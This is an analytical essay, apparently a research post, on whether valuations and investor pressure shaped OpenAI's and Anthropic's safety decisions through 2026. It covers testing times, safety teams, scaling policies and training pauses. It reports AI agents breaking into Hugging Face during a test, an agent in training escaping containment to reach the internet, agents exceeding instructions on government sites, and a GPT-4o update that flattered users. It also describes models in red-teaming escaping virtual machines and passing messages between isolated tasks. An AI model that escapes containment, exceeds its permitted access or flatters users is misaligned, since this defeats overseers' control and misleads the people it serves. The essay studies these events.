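Anthropic's public shareholders have owned their shares for barely two weeks and haven't yet had an annual meeting where they could make proposals. The co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes and could defeat any ordinary proposal. Dissatisfied shareholders can still sell, and the law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that investors will have reasons to press the company if safety decisions hurt the share price. On the day of the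 listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models and not to bend to business or political pressure, so new shareholders have been warned.

### How much private pressure would we hear about?

Most disagreements between a lab and its investors never reach a court. Investors' messages about OpenAI's new directors became public only because Musk sued, and the first version released had the candidates' names blacked out. Without the lawsuit, Nadella could have truthfully said that Microsoft didn't want a board seat, and outsiders wouldn't have known that he had objected to candidates for the other seats.

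Someone might think there is a 50% chance that investors have privately pressed a lab to shorten its testing, and a 20% chance that such pressure would become public. Hearing nothing should then lower the first estimate only to about 44%. The same reasoning applies to private requests for more testing. Investors have less reason to keep those quiet, but they might not want to embarrass the company.

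Investors' public silence doesn't necessarily mean they were indifferent. One Anthropic investor told Albergotti that speaking up might worsen tensions with the administration, and another said the company had asked them to say nothing.

Investors also risk little by supporting safety in public. Hable could safely say that Amodei was right even if it cost money, because a small investor's opinion was unlikely to change what Anthropic did, and praising a popular stand does a venture firm no harm. It would mean more if a large investor had offered to accept a lower return in exchange for a safeguard, or had refused to invest until a lab adopted one. The funding terms that have become public include neither.

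## Did OpenAI's safety practice change as its valuation rose?

Investors can press a lab privately, so this section looks at OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI's valuation rose about 43-fold, from $29 billion in April 2023 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026. Over the same period it cut the time it spends testing models, gave itself a way to lower its safety requirements and broke up several safety teams. In 2026 it also paused training of its most capable models twice.

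### Computing power promised to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" over four years.

Ten months later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The same people said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the share. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have promised the team 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company used 200 units in 2024, five would have been only 2.5% of that year's computing power. OpenAI could also have left nearly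 all of the 20 units until the fourth year without technically breaking its promise.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike didn't say where the computing power went, but *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an online essay, says it was used to train commercial models. Labs build products to earn revenue but also to keep up with rivals, and Leike didn't say which motive led OpenAI to refuse his team's requests.

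### From months of testing to days

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and two months later the Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. An employee told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

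That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had hurried because they wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May. The Journal said the safety staff had nine days, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to check their results. A later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds.

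OpenAI's own assessment, published in August 2024, rated persuasion as a "medium" risk. The company's Preparedness Framework allowed release at that level, so a longer test might well have led to the same decision. But nobody at OpenAI could have been sure of that on launch day, because the data were incomplete.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. One person who had worked on GPT-4 recalled that testers took two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. METR, an independent evaluator, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

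Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems at the time, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its work more efficient. That is plausible for dangers the company already knows how to test for, but automated tests don't help with dangers nobody has thought of yet. The abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 were probably in the second group.

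The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition. In August 2026 Shepparton News gave the same explanation, writing that OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models over several years as competition intensified. The Financial Times story's only connection to investors is its date, eleven days after OpenAI closed its $40 billion round.

### A standard that depends on rivals

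Four days after that story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which now said OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

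A decent argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding OpenAI's version protects few people and loses OpenAI customers. But if several labs have clauses like this, they can lower their standards one after another, each citing the last. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far this can go, though that limit depends on the most careless lab.

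OpenAI didn't mention revenue or investors when it explained the clause. A manager worried about the valuation would have wanted it, but so would a manager who believed the world would be better off if OpenAI stayed ahead of less careful labs.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people, praising bad ideas and validating anger and doubts. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May it explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but a small trial with real users had gone well, and OpenAI went ahead. It called this the wrong decision and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

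That November, The New York Times reported that in trials, people who used the flattering version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have expected something like this, because OpenAI could count return visits and had no test for flattery. Weekly users were also the figure OpenAI most liked to publicize. No published account describes anyone at OpenAI considering the valuation when they approved the update. But investors had paid for a fast-growing audience, and staff who were rewarded for growing it could meet investors' expectations without thinking about them.

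Three days is a quick reversal. OpenAI also published an unusually frank explanation, which it could have avoided by quietly restoring the old version.

### Advertising and the word "safely"

In May 2024 Altman described advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company said it would test adverts in ChatGPT for Americans on the free and cheapest plans, and the test began on 9 February. OpenAI said adverts would help it offer the chatbot to more people. It promised that adverts wouldn't influence the answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health, and that advertisers wouldn't see conversations.

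A monthly subscription brings in the same amount however long the subscriber chats, but advertising brings in more when people stay longer, so it strengthens the incentive behind the flattering update. The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over the decision to run adverts and explained why in the New York Times. She expected the first adverts to follow the company's rules, but thought the business would create strong incentives to override them later. The financial motive is undisputed, but competition also affected the timing. In December 2025 Altman had postponed work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT, because Google's latest model was drawing people away.

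OpenAI also changed how it states its mission. In its US tax filings up to the one for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI removed both "safely" and the phrase about financial return from its filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025, which gives the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

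Critics took this as an admission, but OpenAI had already used the new wording in its 2018 charter, which dealt with safety at length, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The deletion of the financial phrase is more significant, because OpenAI had just given its shareholders unlimited returns and would have found the old claim hard to defend. Still, the wording of a tax form doesn't determine how long a model is tested, so the change is weak evidence about practice.

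### Who does the safety work

After disbanding its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation.

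The changes of July 2026 went further. Heidecke left as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). At the end of the month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Senior members moved to existing teams, each taking charge of a subject such as biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

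Moving safety staff into research teams could help them see problems earlier, and engineers may listen more readily to a colleague than to an inspector from another department. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it closed Superalignment. But someone who reports to the manager responsible for a launch has more to lose by delaying it. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, hard-to-measure work such as safety would instead be a separate job.

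凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI described a recent run of executive departures as part of streamlining the company before its listing. Altman had asked staff to drop side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT and on winning business customers from Anthropic. But OpenAI didn't say it had reorganised the Preparedness staff for the same reason.

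### Two pauses

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the weeks after that reorganisation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it planned to release next. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

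OpenAI also admitted in that post that it hadn't previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company won't pass this cost on to customers. Unlike a pause of a few weeks, this expense continues and reduces OpenAI's margins, which a company preparing to go public would normally want to improve.

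On 7 August OpenAI announced that one of its next models, Astra, might have a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. It said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic said at about the same time that it had no need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two labs on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. By slowing Astra, OpenAI risked letting its main rival get ahead.

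The slowdown was short, however. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "critical", in early September, less than a month after the warning (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI may have built the safeguards quickly. It had never announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much time the safeguards added.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training was answering research questions using a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged in its incident report that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). A safety case is a developer's written argument that a system is safe enough to run. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later,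 but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned to retrain that model from the start. Hours earlier it had disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and lawmakers were already pressing the labs to slow down, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI therefore had reasons besides caution to act. A string of such stories would hurt a company that expects to raise money from the public within a year, so shareholders' interests coincided with safety here.

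*Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes what OpenAI did during the pause. OpenAI built an offline training environment and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. Because the testing found real weaknesses, the pause was more than symbolic. OpenAI then resumed training, four weeks after it had stopped.

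The pause didn't directly cost OpenAI sales, because customers could keep using the released models, but it delayed research on later ones. OpenAI's earlier acts of caution also cost it fairly little. In July 2025 it postponed a model, saying it needed more safety tests, but it had planned to let anyone download that model for free and would have earned nothing directly from it. In February 2026 it held back full access to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking ability, from developers who build on its models, and opened a scheme for vetted security researchers. Those researchers are also potential buyers of its security products, which have since become a major part of its business.

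OpenAI has also published safety evaluations with most of its major models, and in August 2025 it and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors models. The published results don't show how long the tests took, which staff complained about in 2024 and 2025.

### A flat autumn

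OpenAI's run-rate revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's summary. It reached roughly $50 billion by the end of September and was still at that level at the end of November. That was about 20% below the company's target for the quarter, which implies a target of around $62 billion.

People inside OpenAI blamed its flattening revenue on a poor reception for its newest model, GPT-6.2, and on customers who hadn't increased their spending, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore puts the company's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI replied that its run-rate revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing rapidly.

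OpenAI has enough cash to last nearly three years at this year's expected rate of spending. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion and expects to use $45 billion this year. The difficulty is the price investors would pay. For a buyer at a $1.25 trillion valuation to earn 15% a year for five years, OpenAI would need about $250 billion in yearly revenue, assuming it was then valued at ten times revenue. That is five times its revenue run-rate, which hasn't moved for two months. This helps explain why its autumn round was still hard to fill after OpenAI had cut the target to $20 billion.

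On 3 December Brockman sent staff a memo about the planned listing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that the company's most important measure, or "north star", would change from weekly users to "time-discounted revenue", which gives less weight to later sales. Brockman wrote that staff should consider how a project would affect revenue before starting it, and that most projects should look about six months ahead because "two years is an eternity in AI".

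The time horizon affects the cost of a delay more than the discount rate does. At a discount rate of 15% a year, launching two months late costs about 2% of the value of a model that sells for many years, but a third of the revenue of one that a better model replaces after six months. Staff who think in six-month periods will therefore see every extra week of testing as expensive.

The memo is the clearest evidence so far that stock market expectations shape priorities inside OpenAI. Brockman gave the listing as the reason, writing that a public company faces "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". But the passages journalists have published don't concern safety testing, and he also told staff to resist market pressures that "get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). He kept room for long-term work such as using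 AI to develop drugs. He also expected general reasoning models to be the most important source of revenue over the next two years (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI冲刺IPO*).

Three days earlier, Brockman and Altman had published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It is consistent to want every lab to accept limits while telling your own staff to earn more in the meantime. It is too early to know how the memo will affect testing, since the next few launches will be the first under the new measure.

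### What the dates can show

Of the changes that critics object to, eleven have a reasonably clear date. Each row shows OpenAI's latest valuation at the time.

| Date | Change | Valuation | Next funding round or staff share sale | Does money come up in the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About a week to test GPT-4o | $86bn | October 2024 | No; executives wanted to launch before Google's event |
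| May 2024 | Superalignment closed | $86bn | October 2024 | Leike blamed "shiny products" |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closed | $157bn | December 2024 | No |
| April 2025 | Days to test new models | $300bn | October 2025 | No; testers blamed competition |
| April 2025 | Requirements may change after a rival's release | $300bn | October 2025 | No |
| April 2025 | Over-flattering update | $300bn | October 2025 | Only through users' return visits |
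| November 2025 | New mission wording in tax filing | $500bn | February 2026 | A phrase about financial return disappeared |
| February 2026 | Advertising begins | $500bn | Same month | Yes |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closed | $500bn | Same month | No |
| July 2026 | Safety merged into research | $852bn | August 2026 | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Preparedness staff reassigned (OpenAI disputes that the team closed) | $852bn | August 2026 | OpenAI linked executives' departures to its listing |

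Each change in the last five rows came within three months of a deal, but this may be coincidence, because OpenAI sells shares so often. From January 2023 to December 2026 it completed or prepared at least nine sales: in April and November 2023, October and December 2024, March and October 2025, and February, August and November 2026. In 32 of those 48 months it was either in the month of a deal or in one of the three months before it. If the eleven changes had fallen at random, about seven would have landed in those months. Six did, or seven if the shortened tests are dated to March 2025, when the $300 billion round was closing.

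In those same 32 months, OpenAI also postponed its free model, restricted GPT-5.3-Codex and twice paused training. The same method would link these four cautious decisions to share sales, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that selling shares makes OpenAI careful.

The longer trend isn't much better evidence. Testing got shorter as the valuation rose, but over the same years OpenAI also faced stronger rivals, released models more often and automated more of its tests. Faster releases could also have raised the valuation by bringing in revenue. Or a promising new model could have led to both a faster release and a higher valuation, since a lab can launch it and show it to investors within the same few months.

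The dates also don't rule out investor influence. A company that is nearly always preparing to sell shares might be under constant pressure, so changes to its safety practices wouldn't cluster before deals. It would help to compare launches that had to beat a rival's date with launches that had to precede a share sale. GPT-4o is a good example of a rush to beat a rival, since OpenAI's next deal was five months away. The public record has no equally clear example of a model that OpenAI rushed for a share sale when no rival was about to launch.

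## Did Anthropic's safety practice change as its valuation rose?

Anthropic's valuation rose even faster than OpenAI's, from about $18 billion in early 2024 to about $2.2 trillion in December 2026. Its founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought OpenAI gave safety too little attention, so Anthropic ought to resist investors' expectations more than most labs. Over those years, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise and loosened some safeguards that customers disliked. It also withheld a powerful model from the public and postponed training the next one.

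### Staying behind the frontier

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it expected AI's effects to rival those of the industrial revolution and wasn't confident that things would go well. Many people who dealt with the company in those years believed it would train strong models for safety research but sell only models that were no better than its rivals'. At first it acted that way. According to a 2024 profile in Time, it had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out the following March.

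According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier. They then released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and later released models that Anthropic described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Defenders answered that the leaders had promised less than people remembered, and that Claude 3 was only about as good as models OpenAI had released a year earlier.

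Nobody has produced a written promise to hold back, so the evidence that Anthropic broke one is weak. But it had a commercial reason to change course. Its revenue was still tiny in early 2024, and a lab that always sells the second-best model will struggle to multiply its revenue by ten every year. If the critics are right, some early investors put money into a company that had told them it would hold back. Later investors instead paid for tenfold growth.

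### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025, Wired obtained a message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. CNBC had earlier reported that Anthropic turned down Saudi money.

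"I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, as quoted in The American Bazaar. He said Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive. Qatar's sovereign fund joined the $13 billion round that September.

Taking the money is the clearest documented case of Anthropic's leader setting aside a principle because the company needed capital. It wasn't a safety decision, because it didn't shorten a test or weaken a safeguard. No investor had to ask him to set the principle aside. His rivals' spending determined how much he had to raise, which in turn determined whose money he would take.

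### The revenue curve

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that it made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. "We're trying to keep this 10x revenue curve going," he said. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remarks days after Anthropic announced its $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation.

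Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown tenfold in each of the previous three years, to $14 billion. Another tenfold rise would take it to $140 billion by February 2027. Amodei had earlier predicted revenue of up to $70 billion by 2028, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's run-rate revenue was already $68 billion. The company could therefore be about two years ahead of its forecast and still not grow tenfold for a fourth year.

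Amodei evidently still felt pressure just after Anthropic raised $30 billion, though on the simplest account of valuation pressure, not needing another funding round soon should have brought some relief. He explained the pressure as a matter of survival, and had said before that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing as a company". That sounds more like fear of rivals than of shareholders. It was Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who brought up investors, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that they were desperate for a return.

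### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards whenever its models became more dangerous, and to stop training stronger models if the safeguards weren't ready. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, about two weeks after the funding round, dropped the promise to stop training. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

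| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Not to train or release models that could cause catastrophe without measures keeping risk "below acceptable levels" | To publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why the benefits justify the risks |
| If safeguards aren't ready | "We will pause training" until security meets the required standard | No general duty to pause |
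| When Anthropic would still delay | Whenever required safeguards were missing | When it clearly leads in highly capable models, until it loses the lead; or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
| If rivals are careless | It might lower its own requirements, while admitting the danger and pressing the US government to regulate | Stronger safeguards become recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
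| Protecting models from theft by governments | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place | Kept | Kept |

Anthropic's old promise had an exception in a footnote, which grew broader over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version required only that a rival be about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 the same reasoning was in the introduction and applied to most future safeguards. Many readers had missed the footnote, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

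Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, it often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had become dangerous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a slower laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such trials ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone, since the research institute RAND had judged the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

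Anthropic argued in the policy that if one lab stops while others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace, and the lab that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. It also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it triggered expensive safeguards or even a halt. The company may be more honest in a risk report that doesn't automatically stop anything. Their first reaction to the change was negative but became mixed, partly because they had never thought a real pause likely. They still worry that other labs will copy the retreat without the reports, and that Anthropic mostly judges its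 own progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported a harsher view, that of many outsiders who follow the company closely and thought it had broken its commitments.

None of Anthropic's stated reasons concerns investors, and the timing doesn't fit the idea that labs weaken safeguards to get through a funding round, because Anthropic had just received the money. The change could still be linked to investors in another way. Anthropic was widely expected to go public, and share buyers would find it hard to price a promise to stop training under conditions that the company's own tests couldn't clearly identify. Removing the promise before writing a prospectus would have made the company easier to sell, but this link is an inference that nobody involved has stated.

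Two days after the new policy took effect, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand to drop Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within one week, the same leaders gave up a promise that placed no burden on them at the time and kept two limits that threatened much of their business. Leaders who cared only about the valuation would probably have settled with the Pentagon.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the autumn Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed at least protection against theft by hostile governments before training a model at that level. Otherwise it would have had to invoke the footnote and say publicly that it was lowering its standards because of its rivals. Under the new policy, it had to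 publish a report, get an outside review if it redacted the report heavily, and make progress towards security goals that it describes as non-binding.

### Fewer refusals

In early September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about their cost and how often they refused requests. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic aim to balance safety, progress as IPOs near* reported that Anthropic was loosening some safeguards to reduce those complaints, and contrasted this commercially minded release with OpenAI's sober warnings about its own model, Astra.

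Fewer refusals can mean a better safeguard or a weaker one. Suppose a filter checks a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches 99 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, about 10,000 harmless requests fail. The lab could improve the filter so that it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, or make it more permissive, so that it blocks only 1,000 harmless requests but catches only 90 of the dangerous ones. In the second case, customers would see 90% fewer wrongful refusals, but they wouldn't notice that the number of dangerous requests getting through had risen from one to ten.

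Axios' account is the only report of the change, and it doesn't make clear which of these Anthropic did. Anthropic had also built a way to monitor business use of its models without reading private data, which could catch some misuse after it happened.

The timing fits the critics' case better than the timing of the policy revision does. Anthropic published its prospectus about seven weeks later, and its revenue growth was slowing. But Mowshowitz attributes the slow quarter to customers who disliked several new Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A lab losing customers to a rival would want fewer refusals even if it had no shareholders.

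### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also reports that the organisers cited the February decision on pausing. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they didn't all want the same thing from the company.

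More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, spoke at the protest, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The prospectus gives the accusation some support. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also thought the prospectus played down both the dangers and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company seem normal to investors. If he is right, writing for investors made Anthropic's public account of the risks milder, whether or not its testing changed.

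The closest thing to a reply was *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which defended the company's record twelve days later. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also described how one lab can improve the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. He still thought stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

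That last assurance is weaker than the one Anthropic had withdrawn. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least compare a published threshold with published test results, but they can't check what Amodei believes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests and sometimes doesn't.

### A model for selected partners

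Anthropic's first important act of restraint in 2026 was limiting the release of Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave it first to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws before criminals could exploit them. In June Anthropic still hadn't released it widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

Anthropic gave up some sales by holding Mythos back, though nobody outside the company knows how many. Its run-rate revenue still more than doubled between March and May, so the decision didn't put it in difficulty. It was also short of computing power that spring, and a lab without enough chips to serve its existing customers loses less by withholding a large model that it could hardly have run for everybody anyway. The partners were also potential buyers, as were the security researchers to whom OpenAI had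 offered GPT-5.3-Codex. The decision therefore cost Anthropic fairly little, though that doesn't make it insincere.

### Six weeks

Anthropic gave up more with its November delay. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to make the model follow its developers' intentions more reliably. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough. He argued that six weeks is a lot to give up because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

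He announced other measures at the same time:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | In force; some launches have slipped |
| Dozens of technical staff moved from teams that make models more capable to safety and security | Done in recent months |
| More than 100 further staff to move, including senior leaders | Under way |
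| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later models | An experiment, which may grow longer |

The staff moves, which Constantin and Nolan both describe, may be the most expensive measure because researchers who can train frontier models are scarce. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and all the measures together "first steps" that he hoped to formalise, so Anthropic can drop any of them without breaking a commitment. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic is trying.

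The six-week delay, the headline measure, may have the least effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported forecasts from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will start the January run with better methods than it would have had in November. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

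The six-week pause could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal, even if it changes no forecasts. Its stated purpose wasn't to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Outsiders will find its value hard to judge. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another pointed to the staff moves as a real sacrifice, and a third thought that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. The first reader's question remains open because Anthropic hasn't published how it used those chips in November.

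### What made the delay affordable

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic still had nearly all of the $141 billion it had ever raised, and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The November share sales brought its cash to about $249 billion, minus whatever it has spent since the prospectus. A six-week delay could not plausibly have left Anthropic short of money, and its shares jumped on the day of the announcement.

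Some of the drawbacks of delaying training were also unusually small. A lab that puts off a large training run can use the chips to serve customers, and Anthropic had been short of chips earlier in the year. Its rivals could not take full advantage of the delay either, since OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models for four weeks that autumn.

Anthropic's comfortable position depends on growth. It has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. If those payments were spread evenly over ten years, which is only a guess, they would come to $80 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Its cash would cover about three years of such payments. So the company can easily afford to lose six weeks, but not to stop growing for several years.

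### Would restraint survive a shortage of money?

Setting Anthropic's decisions beside its finances shows how little its restraint has been tested:

| Date | Decision | Latest valuation | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Released Claude 3 Opus | about $18bn | Tiny revenue, heavy need for capital |
| July 2025 | Sought money from Gulf states | $61.5bn | About to raise $13bn |
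| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause | $380bn | Had just raised $30bn |
| February 2026 | Refused the Pentagon | $380bn | Had just raised $30bn |
| Spring 2026 | Gave Mythos only to partners | $380bn | Revenue more than doubling in three months |
| September 2026 | Loosened some safeguards | $965bn | Growth slowing, prospectus weeks away |
| November 2026 | Delayed training and paused releases | $1.5tn at listing | About $249bn in cash |

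All three cases of restraint in the table came when Anthropic had just raised money or was growing very fast. Of the four decisions that critics dislike, three came when it needed capital or its growth was slowing. The exception is the policy revision, the most important of the four. Seven decisions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Anthropic also faced competition from rivals in every period when money was tight.

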